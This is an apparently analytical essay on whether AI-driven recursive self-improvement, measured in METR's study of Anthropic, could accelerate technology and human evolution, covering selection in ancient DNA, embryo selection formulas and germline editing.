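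The result also depends on the method. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look faster. "Twice as fast" means twice as many index points a year, but nobody knows whether a point at the top of the index represents the same improvement as one lower down.

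Outsiders can't easily check the study, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

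In informal polls, employees gave a far larger figure, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Under the formula for bottlenecks, the company would develop models about 1.8 times as fast if AI made half the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged.

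Despite these doubts, the study is better evidence of feedback than anything available when Thorstad and Walsh wrote. It suggests that AI already contributes a good deal to its own development in at least one company. But one rise in pace, measured over a year, can't show whether the pace will keep rising.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

AI could double the speed of AI research without starting a runaway process. A tool that makes every researcher twice as productive gives one lasting improvement. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to lead to further improvements that are at least as large.

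Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities around it. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Suppose a 10 per cent improvement in AI raises research output by 5 per cent, and this extra research improves AI by another 4 per cent. The elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, and their product is 0.4. The next round adds 1.6 per cent, the one after that 0.64 per cent, and the total, including the initial 10 per cent, stays below 17 per cent. If the product were above 1, each round would add more than the last.

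A rough calculation published in September, before METR finished its study of Anthropic, indicates that current feedback loops are too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be getting stronger. This is compatible with METR's finding, because a product below 1 still amplifies every improvement people make.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow AI abilities from broad ones. AI might become very good at raising scores on AI research benchmarks without improving as much at other valuable work. The loop could then run quickly inside AI laboratories but have little effect elsewhere. METR's results on judgement suggest this is a real possibility.

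Early gains may also be the easiest. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples from the low branches. A company that sends in thousands of these robots will see its harvest jump, but that jump is weak evidence about next year's harvest unless the robots also learn to reach higher branches.

Mowshowitz is more alarmed. He writes that naively extrapolating METR's results would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, less than a year away. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But according to Infobae, it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and had no confidence in this conclusion.

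### Faster AI or a faster world?

All these measurements concern progress in AI, but the accelerating-change argument is about technology as a whole. Faster progress in AI would support the argument only if other industries sped up too.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus argued that whether cheaper computing speeds up economic growth depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs, such as workers and buildings. If it can replace them easily, firms will switch to computing as it gets cheaper, and a growing share of the economy will improve as fast as computers do. If it can't, cheaper computing soon stops mattering. For example, if computing makes up 5 per cent of the cost of a product and nothing can replace the other 95 per cent, free computing would cut that cost by 5 per cent and no further.

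Nordhaus tested whether a singularity was approaching. If it were, productivity and wages should grow faster and faster, capital should earn a rising share of national income, and computers and software should make up a rising share of capital. Most of these predictions failed. Capital's share of income and the share of capital made up of computers and software were both rising, but so slowly that he thought they would take about a century to reach the levels he associated with a singularity.

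His data predate the recent advances in AI, so the tests need repeating. The productivity test still fails, because American productivity is growing no faster than it did in the early 2000s. That result can't rule out a later effect, because Anthropic's acceleration dates only from October 2025, and even a very useful AI system would need time to change how other firms work.

AI researchers have long been divided over whether this will happen. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked about the argument that AI-run research would make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave the argument roughly even odds of being broadly correct, as in surveys since 2016.

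So far, the evidence of faster progress outside AI comes mostly from particular tasks. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which MacAskill and Moorhouse say would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years by experiment. But this enormous gain was in one step of biology. Knowing a protein's structure is an early step towards a new medicine, and the speed of the trials that follow is still limited by how quickly human bodies respond.

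## What would it mean for human evolution to speed up?

Claiming that AI could make people evolve faster requires knowing how fast they evolve now. Biologists mainly measure this by tracking how much the average of a trait, such as height, changes each generation, or how quickly one version of a gene replaces another.

### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict the movement of a trait with a short equation:

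R = h²S.

S is the selection differential, the difference between the trait's average among parents (counting each parent once per child) and its average in the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. R is the response, the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

If parents average 0.1 standard deviations above the population on a trait with a heritability of 0.5, the population's average rises by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 standard deviations per generation. (A standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) The other half of the parents' advantage came from things like diet or luck, which children don't inherit through their genes. At that rate, a rise of one standard deviation takes 20 generations, or 500 to 600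 years if a generation is 25 to 30 years.

Stronger selection would be the easiest way to speed this up. If only the top tenth of the population for some trait had children, S would be about 1.75 and the trait would move almost 0.9 standard deviations in one generation. Cattle breeders can select this harshly. Embryo selection and gene editing might have similar effects without restricting who becomes a parent. Human generation length is much harder to change. Fruit flies, by comparison, go through 20 generations in less than a year.

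A trait can also change quickly without evolution. The average height of Dutch men rose by about 20 centimetres in 150 years, or nearly three standard deviations in about six generations. Most of that increase came from better food and health.

### Hawks's hundredfold acceleration

Biologists measure the strength of selection on a single gene variant with the selection coefficient, s. If s is 1 per cent, carriers have about 101 surviving children for every 100 that the same number of non-carriers have.

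In *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007), the anthropologist John Hawks and four colleagues concluded that selection had accelerated greatly during the last 40,000 years. They estimated the ages of mutations using DNA from living people of northern European, West African and East Asian ancestry. A new mutation first appears on one chromosome, near whatever variants that chromosome already carries. In each generation, chromosomes swap pieces, which gradually separates the mutation from those variants. If a mutation spreads quickly, many people carry it within a long stretch of the original chromosome. The length of that stretch gives the mutation's approximate age.

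The group found between 2,300 and just over 3,000 such variants in each of the three samples. Many dated from around 10,000 years ago and few from 80,000 years ago. This pattern doesn't prove acceleration, because the method could detect only variants found on about 22 to 78 per cent of chromosomes, and most older ones would already have spread beyond that range. The group therefore asked what would have happened if the recent rate had always applied.

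In *Our new paper on why human evolution accelerated*, Hawks puts the recent rate at about one favourable change every two years. Humans and chimpanzees have evolved separately for about six million years, or twelve million counting both lineages, so at that rate they would differ by about six million favourable changes. But their proteins differ by only about 40,000 amino acids, and selection may account for a third of these. After allowing for changes elsewhere in the genome, Hawks concluded that the recent rate was about 100 times faster than it could have been for most of human evolution.

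He attributes the acceleration to population growth, together with new diets, diseases and ways of living. Twice as many people produce twice as many mutations, just as they produce twice as many inventions in Kremer's model. Helpful mutations still usually die out by chance. One with a selective advantage s has a probability of about 2s of surviving, so even a 5 per cent advantage gives it only about a one in ten chance.

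Hawks has good grounds for rejecting a constant rate if his group's recent rate is roughly right. But if nine-tenths of the variants were false positives, the acceleration would be tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Some probably were false positives, because variants can become common by chance when a population shrinks and then expands, and this can look like selection. *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations* describes how *FADS*, a group of genes for processing dietary fats, seemed to show strong selection in Native Americans until ancient DNA revealed that the signal was largely an artefact. The variants found by scans of modern DNA are also often shared between neighbouring populations in much the same way as DNA unaffected by selection.

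Modern genomes also show recent selection better than older selection, because later mixing between populations hides the earlier signals. *1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe* compared the selected regions it found with those from an earlier scan of living Europeans. The earlier scan had detected seven of the regions from the historical period, one from the Bronze Age and none from the early farming period. Someone compiling a list of milestones has a similar problem if they know more about recent centuries than earlier ones.

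Another dispute concerns complete sweeps, in which a variant spreads to everyone. *Selective sweeps in humans* (Collins 2012) quotes geneticists who found little trace of recent complete sweeps and concluded that there had probably been no major adaptive episodes since people left Africa. Hawks replied that he would expect this, because the recent sweeps were still under way. His reply is reasonable, but the case for acceleration then depends on partial sweeps.

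### Selection in ancient DNA

Geneticists can use ancient DNA to track how common genetic variants were over time. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people who lived in Europe and the Near East over a span of 18,000 years. For each variant, they tested whether when people lived helped predict who carried it, after allowing for how closely everyone in the sample was related. A steady trend across many separate populations suggests selection, whereas a single large migration shifts the frequencies of variants across the genome.

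They identified 479 places in the genome where they put the probability of selection above 99 per cent. The previous record for one study was 21. The typical selection coefficient was 0.86 per cent, which is strong by evolutionary standards, but in their model a variant with that advantage still takes nearly 5,000 years to go from 1 to 2 per cent of chromosomes. Some variants spread much faster. One that greatly increases the risk of coeliac disease rose from almost nothing to about 20 per cent in 4,000 years, possibly because it protected people against some infection.

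Yet steady selection of this kind caused only about 2 per cent of the changes in the frequency of genetic variants. Migration, chance and other forces caused the rest. This makes it hard to accept Hawks's claim, quoted by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, that people today differ more genetically from people of 5,000 years ago than those people did from Neanderthals. It might be true of changes due to selection, but not of the whole genome.

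Akbari and colleagues also calculated polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many variants. The table converts their results to a common scale, using their generation length of 29 years, and compares them with the breeder's equation example.

| Measure | Change per generation (standard deviations) | Time to move one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.05 | 580 years |
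| Score for light skin | +0.005 | 5,600 years |
| Score for body fat | −0.003 | 9,600 years |
| Score for intelligence-test results | +0.002 | 13,500 years |
| Score for years of schooling | +0.002 | 15,900 years |

These are standard deviations of the scores. The traits would have changed less, because a score captures only part of the genetic influence on a trait.

It is also unclear which traits selection favoured, since there are no intelligence test results from the Bronze Age. Zimmer (2026) points out in the *New York Times* that variants linked to smoking became rarer in Europe over 10,000 years, although Europeans have smoked tobacco for only about 460 years. Those variants must have affected some other trait.

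Other geneticists find the 479 strongest cases more convincing than the rest. Akbari and colleagues estimate that there were at least 3,800 cases of selection, but Graham Coop told Zimmer that the evidence for that larger number is weaker. Iain Mathieson, who led an earlier ancient-DNA study with some of the same researchers, was less convinced by the polygenic results. Akbari and colleagues checked the schooling result against genetic studies of East Asians, whose population history is separate, and found the same trend. This makes an error caused by European migrations less likely, though it doesn't show what the variants did in ancient people.

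### Has selection itself become stronger?

The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* presents acceleration as the main finding, but the paper it describes is more cautious. If hundreds of variants had always been under such strong selection, many should by now be universal on one continent and absent from another, but hardly any are. This may be because selection became stronger after farming began, or because it often changed direction, so variants rose and fell in frequency without becoming universal.

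There is evidence that selection sped up for some traits and slowed down for others. Selection on traits related to immunity and metabolism was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming, when people lived in smaller groups and farther from livestock. A variant that increases the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost nothing to 9 per cent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, and has since fallen to 3 per cent. By contrast, selection on the scores for schooling, income and intelligence tests had largely faded by about 2,000 years ago.

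The geneticist David Reich, who co-wrote the study, also doubts that population growth explains the increase. In an interview for Dwarkesh's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, he argued that selection of half a per cent or more works well even in a population of 10,000, and that most of the useful variants already existed. He also said that among a million people, every possible mutation occurs within a few generations. But his own figures of 30 new mutations per person and three billion positions in the genome suggest that, in a population that size, a given position would mutate about once in 100 generations, and most helpful mutations then die out. Population growth could therefore matter for traits that need one rare mutation. Reich's main point, that most of the useful variants already existed, is stronger, because about two-thirds of the favoured variants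 in the study were either the original human version or far older than the selection on them.

### Selection today

Biologists can also measure selection in living people by checking who has more children. In *Natural selection in a contemporary human population* (2010), Sean Byars and colleagues used decades of medical records from Framingham, Massachusetts, and found that shorter and slightly heavier women had more children. They predicted that if the same selection continued for ten generations, the average woman would be about 2 centimetres shorter, a change of roughly 0.03 standard deviations per generation.

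In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017), Augustine Kong and colleagues found a similar pace in Iceland. Among about 130,000 people born between 1910 and 1990, the average polygenic score for schooling fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade, because people with higher scores tended to have fewer children. The change was about 16 times as fast as the ancient trend and in the opposite direction.

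This doesn't mean that human evolution has become 16 times faster. Rises and falls cancel out over thousands of years, so the average change over a long period can be slow even if the changes within it were fast. The tuberculosis variant's frequency moved about 15 percentage points in all, but ended up only about 3 points above where it started. In 1983 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich compared hundreds of published rates of evolution across many species and found that the shorter the period of measurement, the faster evolution appeared to be. Showing that human evolution has sped up therefore requires comparing periods of similar length.

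### From natural selection to thought to machines

Kurzweil treats human evolution and technological progress as one accelerating process. In his account, the first cells took billions of years to evolve, but *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands. The pace then became too fast for DNA, so evolution continued through technology. He expects the next step to be a hybrid of biological and nonbiological thinking.

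In 1993, Vinge connected evolution to the singularity more carefully. Natural selection tests a solution by letting animals live or die with it. People can imagine the result instead, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He argued that machines running such simulations much faster still would take us as far from our human past as we are from other animals. In notes for a 2005 talk, he again suggested that the rise of humans within the animal kingdom was perhaps the closest analogy to the singularity.

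People who moved to a cold region might evolve thicker body hair over hundreds of generations, but a tailor can make a coat in a day, and a machine might design a better one in a second. Vinge's comparison works well for the speed of solving problems, but it doesn't imply that the people wearing the coats evolve faster. They may evolve more slowly, since a good coat removes the advantage of body hair. Technology can also strengthen selection, as dairy farming did when it favoured adults who could digest milk. Faster invention could therefore speed up or slow down genetic change.

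### Does evolution speed up by itself?

Kurzweil claims that every evolutionary process accelerates, so he needs more than an analogy, but the history of life gives his claim only weak support. His timeline, like his list of paradigm shifts, has no common unit for its steps, and it follows only the branch that led to people. Someone writing about beetles or bacteria would choose different steps and might find no acceleration towards the present. He also measures early changes over billions of years and later ones over much shorter periods, which makes the later ones look faster for the reason Gingerich found.

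Some innovations probably made later evolution easier. DNA stores information reliably, and sexual reproduction combines helpful mutations from different parents. Both fit Kurzweil's idea that each stage provides tools for the next. But a few such improvements over billions of years don't amount to a steadily rising rate of evolution.

Hawks's account of human genes also gives a reason to expect slowdowns. A population in a stable environment gradually runs out of helpful mutations because it is already well adapted, which he thinks is why species with very large populations don't always evolve quickly. Selection speeds up when the environment changes. The microbiologist Richard Lenski has tested this directly by keeping twelve populations of *E. coli* bacteria in constant conditions since 1988. They have kept improving over tens of thousands of generations, but more and more slowly.

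### Does "evolution" keep one meaning?

A deliberate change can still count as evolution. Biologists regard the breeding of dogs from wolves as evolution, although people chose which animals would mate. If parents used gene editing and the edited variants became common over several generations, humanity would have evolved, whether or not an AI had designed the edits.

A faster computer does not count as human evolution in the biological sense, because it leaves the heritable traits of the people who use it unchanged. This is where the argument risks equivocation, meaning that it uses one word in two senses. Laid out in full, it runs like this:

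1. Human evolution has been slow, because genes take many generations to spread.
2. Technology is a continuation of evolution.
3. AI will make technology advance much faster.

Conclusion: AI will make human evolution much faster.

In the first premise, "evolution" means genetic change in a population. In the second, it means something like the growth of useful complexity, including technology. The conclusion doesn't follow if either meaning is used throughout. The second premise is false under the genetic meaning. Under the broader meaning, the first premise is misleading, because the human part of the process has included tools, languages and farming for thousands of years and was never limited to the speed of genes. Vinge largely avoids this problem because he offers his comparison as an analogy.

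The best reply is that biologists have good reason to define evolution without mentioning genes. Darwin described evolution without knowing what genes were. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that they differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and that offspring resemble their parents. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett called natural selection "substrate-neutral", meaning that it works in any material that meets those conditions, in the way that long division works on paper or in a computer. Tools arguably meet Lewontin's conditions too, because their designs vary, buyers prefer some to others, and engineers copy the successful ones.

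By Lewontin's definition, Kurzweil can say that technology evolves in the same sense that organisms do. Engineers don't vary their designs at random, but Lewontin's conditions don't require random variation. Engineers also combine separate lines of invention, as when they added cameras to telephones, but bacteria also pick up genes from unrelated species.

But two processes that fit the same definition can evolve at different speeds. Lenski's bacteria meet Lewontin's conditions and their evolution is slowing down, so evidence of acceleration has to come from each process separately. The definition also requires one to say which population is evolving. If engineers copy and improve a program, the programs evolve. Influenza viruses evolve so fast that people need a new vaccine almost every year, but this isn't evidence that the people they infect are evolving at the same pace. To infer faster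 human evolution from faster technology, Kurzweil has to show either that the technology changes what people inherit or that it has become part of what a human being is.

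## Could AI speed up genetic change through embryo selection and gene editing?

Parents who choose among their embryos, or have one edited, change the genes their children inherit. If enough parents did this, humanity would evolve in the ordinary biological sense. How much AI could speed this up depends on how much each method can change a population's genes and which steps take the most time.

### Choosing the best of ten embryos

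Companies already sell polygenic embryo selection to couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF). It has four steps.

1. A doctor collects several eggs from the mother, and a laboratory fertilises them.
2. After about five days, a technician takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA.
3. A computer gives each embryo a polygenic score for a trait, such as height or the risk of diabetes. Geneticists develop these scores by studying the DNA of hundreds of thousands of adults.
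4. The doctor transfers the embryo with the best score to the womb.

The average gain over a randomly chosen embryo, in standard deviations of the trait, is

gain = i × √(r²/2).

Here r² is the share of the trait's variation in the population that the score explains. The formula halves it because only about half of the population's genetic variation occurs between full siblings, and a couple choosing among their own embryos can't use the variation between families. The number i is how far the best of several random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, which is 1.54 standard deviations for ten draws.

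If a score explains 10 per cent of the variation in a trait, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gains 1.54 × √0.05 = 0.34 standard deviations. That is about 5 IQ points or 2 centimetres of height.

| Embryos | Score explains 5% | Score explains 10% | Score explains 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.12 |
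| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 1.45 |

The gain from selecting embryos grows with the square root of the share of variation in a trait that the genetic score explains, so a score that explains four times as much only doubles the gain. Extra embryos help even less, since going from ten to a thousand also roughly doubles it. Few couples have even ten, as a typical IVF cycle yields about five embryos that a clinic can test. In *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied 310 cycles that couples at a Chinese hospital undertook to screen out serious inherited diseases. Only 55 per cent of the cycles produced three or more embryos fit to transfer.

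### Why estimates range from 3 to 11 IQ points

Published estimates of the IQ gain from choosing the best of ten embryos differ almost fourfold. Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) gives the highest, in effect assuming that geneticists will one day be able to read all the variants whose effects add up. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), by Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, gives the lowest. It applied the scores available at the time to embryos simulated by combining the DNA of real adults. Two other estimates, in the writer Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* and the critical essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, are based on the best that a score built from common variants could ever do.

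| Estimate | Variation explained | Published gain | Gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | about 50% | 11.5 points | 11.5 |
| Gwern | 33% | 9 points | 9.4 |
| *Science fictions* | 14% | 6 points | 6.1 |
| Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | 3 points | 3.4 |

The formula reproduces all four, so the disagreement is about how accurate the scores are or could become. Gwern's 33 per cent comes from studies of unrelated people, and the essay's 14 per cent comes from comparing siblings. Among unrelated people, a score also reflects differences in upbringing. If some variants are more common in well-off families, they will seem to raise test results even if they do nothing. Embryos from one couple would all have the same parents and the same home, so this part of the score's accuracy disappears, and the sibling figure is the better guide.

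That figure may still be too low. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, written by members of Karavani's team, notes that current genetic scores use only common variants, so including rarer ones could improve them. Short intelligence tests also give noisy results, which makes genetic scores look less accurate than they are. The scores have improved since 2019. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, put the best prediction of cognitive abilities among unrelated people at up to 11 per cent. One commercial developer has since reported 16 per cent on a short reasoning test. Its figures for siblings imply a gain of nearly 6 points from selecting among ten embryos, but outsiders can't check the claim because the developer keeps its method secret.

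The result for one child can also differ widely from the average gain. Karavani and colleagues estimated the effect of selection for parents of average IQ if a genetic score explained 15 per cent of the variation in IQ, three times as much as in 2019. Their child's IQ would probably fall between 88 and 125, compared with 73 to 127 without selection, and would have about a one in four chance of being below average. The narrower range assumes that the score and the parents' own IQs together capture all the genetic influence, which no score does today. The team then looked at 28 large families with grown-up children, about ten per family. Choosing the child with the highest genetic score for height would have picked the tallest in only a quarter of the families, compared with one in ten expected by chance.

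### Small shifts and large reductions in risk

Companies mostly advertise lower risks of disease, where the same small shift can look much bigger. The best of the seventeen disease scores in *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks*, a 2025 preprint, explained 21 per cent of the variation in susceptibility to type 2 diabetes. If it worked equally well between siblings, the best of ten embryos would be about half a standard deviation less susceptible. For a disease that affects 10 per cent of people, that would cut the risk to about 3 per cent.

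The reduction is so large because many people who get a disease are only just susceptible enough to get it. How much it improves health depends on the disease. *Science fictions* gives the example of severe obesity, defined as a body mass index above 40. Choosing the best of ten embryos lowers the expected index by about one point but cuts the number of cases by almost 45 per cent. Someone whose index falls from 41 to 40 no longer counts as a case but has nearly all the same health problems. For cancer, which a person either has or doesn't have, the reduction could be a real health benefit.

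The benefit also depends on how embryos are chosen. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) found in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* that discarding only the highest-risk embryos hardly helps, whereas choosing the lowest-risk embryo can nearly halve the risk of some diseases.

The data on real embryos are less impressive. Wang and colleagues tested a breast cancer score on 184 women from families in which one sister had the disease and another did not. Given one woman with the disease and one without, the score ranked them correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Choosing among the 1,722 embryos by the score rather than by appearance under the microscope lowered the chosen embryo's risk ranking by an average of 12 places out of 100. Nobody knows whether that would prevent any cancers, because no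 child chosen with a polygenic score is near the age at which most breast cancers appear.

### From one child to a population

If parents in 1 per cent of births chose the highest-scoring of ten embryos, using a polygenic score that explains 10 per cent of the variance in a trait, the population's average for that trait would rise by 0.0034 standard deviations per generation. For IQ, that is about a twentieth of a point.

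This is tiny, but natural selection on such traits is slow too. A fair comparison uses the change in the score itself, as the ancient-DNA studies did. The best of ten embryos scores about 1.09 standard deviations above its siblings' average, so if 1 per cent of couples chose this way, the population's average score would rise by 0.011 standard deviations per generation. For a schooling score, that is about five times the ancient trend that Akbari and colleagues found, and enough to offset a little over a third of the recent decline in Iceland. If every couple chose this way, the score would rise more than 500 times as fast as the ancient trend.

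How much embryo selection would speed up human evolution depends mostly on how many people use it. Going from 1 per cent of births to all of them would multiply the effect by a hundred, while quadrupling the accuracy of the genetic scores would double it. IVF accounts for only about 2.6 per cent of American births, which limits selection unless fertile couples start using IVF.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich told D'Agostino, in *Optimized Offspring*, that he doubts selection by the rich would have lasting genetic effects unless they married only one another. He is right that a separate genetic class would soon dissolve. If selected people and their descendants have children with unselected partners, each child inherits half the advantage on average, and each grandchild a quarter. But if each family has two children, the advantage spreads across two children and then four grandchildren,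 so the population's average keeps the whole gain unless something selects against it.

### Breeding without waiting for children

Embryo selection does not shorten human generations. A proposal called iterated embryo selection would avoid this limit by breeding several generations in the laboratory.

1. A laboratory makes embryos from several couples and picks the best-scoring ones.
2. It grows stem cells from them, and turns those cells into eggs and sperm.
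3. It crosses eggs and sperm from different families to make new embryos, and picks the best again.
4. After as many rounds as it wants, it transfers an embryo to a womb.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says in *New Paper* (2013) that it first described the idea in 2009. A commenter on the forum thread *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* traced the idea to a 1998 paper by Chris Haley and Peter Visscher on livestock breeding.

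If a round took six months, as some advocates suppose, and each added 0.34 standard deviations, ten rounds would add 3.4 in five years. Ordinary embryo selection would take ten generations, or 250 to 300 years, to do the same. The real gain would be smaller, because each round reduces the genetic variation available to the next. The score would also become less reliable, because geneticists calibrate it on existing people, and after several rounds the embryos would have combinations of variants that no living person has. Errors from growing cells in a dish could also build up.

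Dairy farming provides the nearest real test. Breeders used to wait for a bull's daughters to produce milk before deciding whether to breed from him widely, but they now choose young bulls by their DNA. *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals in US Holstein dairy cattle as a result of genomic selection* (García-Ruiz et al., 2016) reports that the age at which bulls fathered the next generation of breeding bulls fell from about seven years to under two and a half. Genetic gains in milk yield then came 50 to 100 per cent faster, a smaller increase than the drop in generation length might suggest. Breeders can also correct their scores every year by measuring the milk of millions of cows, whereas anyone breeding human embryos in a dish would have no results to check until a child grew up.

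The missing step is making the eggs and sperm. Hikabe and colleagues grew mouse eggs from stem cells and produced healthy pups (*Reconstitution in vitro of the entire cycle of the mouse female germ line*, 2016). The method was still very inefficient in 2023, when the same laboratory made eggs from male mice and only 7 of the 630 embryos it transferred became pups. Nobody has reported a human birth from eggs or sperm made this way. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first one in the 2030s. Iterated selection would need the whole cycle to work safely many times in a row.

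### Ten edits in one embryo

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm directly, so unlike embryo selection, it can add a variant that neither parent carries. The biologist Craig Venter imagined technology that would "speed up biological evolution to the pace of social evolution". Editing comes closest to that because it doesn't need several generations to build up a change in one family.

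Most common diseases involve thousands of variants, but Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues calculated in *Heritable polygenic editing* (2025) that editing a few well-chosen ones would greatly reduce risk. (Peter Visscher, the lead author, also co-wrote the 1998 livestock paper.) In their model, up to ten edits cut the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10 per cent to 0.2 per cent. On the usual bell-curve model, this lowers susceptibility by about 1.6 standard deviations, compared with half a standard deviation from using the best diabetes score to choose among ten embryos.

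A few edits can have such a large effect in the model because they target the most influential variants and give the embryo the protective version of each. Some of these versions are rare, so natural reproduction would almost never combine them all in one child.

But the model assumes that geneticists know which variants cause the disease. Usually they know only the region of the genome, because people tend to inherit nearby variants together, so all of them are associated with the disease. A polygenic score can predict disease using a harmless variant near the one that causes it, but editing that harmless variant wouldn't reduce the risk. The model also assumes that each variant has the same effect in an edited embryo as it had on average in the adults geneticists studied.

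In the same issue, *Nature* printed a reply, *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), in which Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell argue that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain. A columnist for The New World agreed with them, noting that everyone in the debate accepts that editing tools still make mistakes. Visscher and colleagues also call polygenic editing speculative. Nobody has perfect knowledge or perfect tools, but their calculation is useful as an estimate of what editing would achieve with both.

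Actual editing is far behind what the model assumes. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He targeted one gene, *CCR5*, but did not produce the protective mutation he intended. D'Agostino reports that in June 2026 researchers at Columbia University described using base editing, which rewrites single letters of DNA, with much more accurate results and far less damage to chromosomes than in earlier experiments. Other scientists have not yet reviewed that work, and its leader, Dieter Egli, says the method is not ready for reproductive use. No one has shown that they can make ten correct edits in a human embryo and leave the rest of its DNA intact.

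Low uptake would also limit the effect of gene editing. If 1 per cent of babies had the ten edits and the edits worked exactly as modelled, the population's lifetime risk of diabetes would fall from 10 to 9.9 per cent.

### Genes with several effects, and scores that travel badly

Many variants affect more than one trait, which geneticists call pleiotropy. *CCR5* is an example, because the working gene may help fight other infections, including severe West Nile virus. Carmi Lab warns that variants associated with higher IQ are also associated with higher risks of anorexia and autism. Parents who chose an embryo by its score for one trait could therefore also select for another without knowing it.

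Parents could score each embryo on every trait they care about and choose the best overall. But if they give equal weight to several unrelated traits, the gain in each is divided by the square root of the number of traits. With four traits, choosing the best of ten embryos yields a gain of 0.17 standard deviations in each, instead of the 0.34 from selecting on one trait alone.

Scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people studied, most of whom had European ancestry. Populations differ in which neighbouring variants occur together, so a marker that reliably indicates a nearby causal variant in one population may not do so in another. Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical use of current polygenic risk scores may exacerbate health disparities*, found that, compared with people of European ancestry, scores were on average about 4.5 times less accurate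 for people of African ancestry and about half as accurate for East Asians. Because the gain from selection depends on the square root of this accuracy, couples of African ancestry would get slightly less than half the gain for the same price.

### What AI adds

AI has produced measurable results at four stages of embryo selection and gene editing, some of which would speed up genetic change much more than others.

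AI is already very good at interpreting genetic variants. In *Accurate proteome-wide missense variant effect prediction with AlphaMissense* (2023), Cheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a model to classify 89 per cent of the 71 million possible single-letter changes that would alter one building block of a human protein as probably harmful or probably harmless. Human experts had classified about 0.1 per cent. Most variants in polygenic scores lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes, where effects are harder to predict. A later DeepMind model, AlphaGenome, covers those regions and matched or beat the best earlier models in 24 of 26 tests of variant effects. Such predictions matter most for gene editing, which must target the variant that causes an effect rather than one that lies near it.

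AI has also designed gene editors. Ruffolo and colleagues (2025), in *Design of highly functional genome editors by modelling CRISPR–Cas sequences*, trained a language model on natural editing proteins and used it to generate new ones. In human cells, the best of these cut its targets about as often as the standard protein but made roughly 95 per cent fewer cuts at the wrong sites they checked. These were cells in a dish, where a failed edit harms no one, whereas a single wrong cut in an embryo could end up in every cell of a person and of that person's descendants.

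AI has done little to improve polygenic scores. *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores* (Kelemen et al., 2025) compared neural networks with linear models on 28 traits, and the linear models predicted better. Neural networks are good at finding complicated interactions, but the effects of common variants mostly just add up. Better scores have come mainly from studying more people and measuring their traits more carefully.

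AI can search for the right conditions to grow cells, which is the kind of problem that holds back efforts to make human eggs and sperm in the laboratory. Kanda and colleagues (2022), in *Robotic search for optimal cell culture in regenerative medicine*, used an AI-controlled robot to turn stem cells into retinal cells. The robot chose and tested 143 recipes in 111 days and raised the cells' quality score by 88 per cent. It could not make the cells grow faster, so each batch still took weeks, and a human egg takes much longer to make than a retinal cell.

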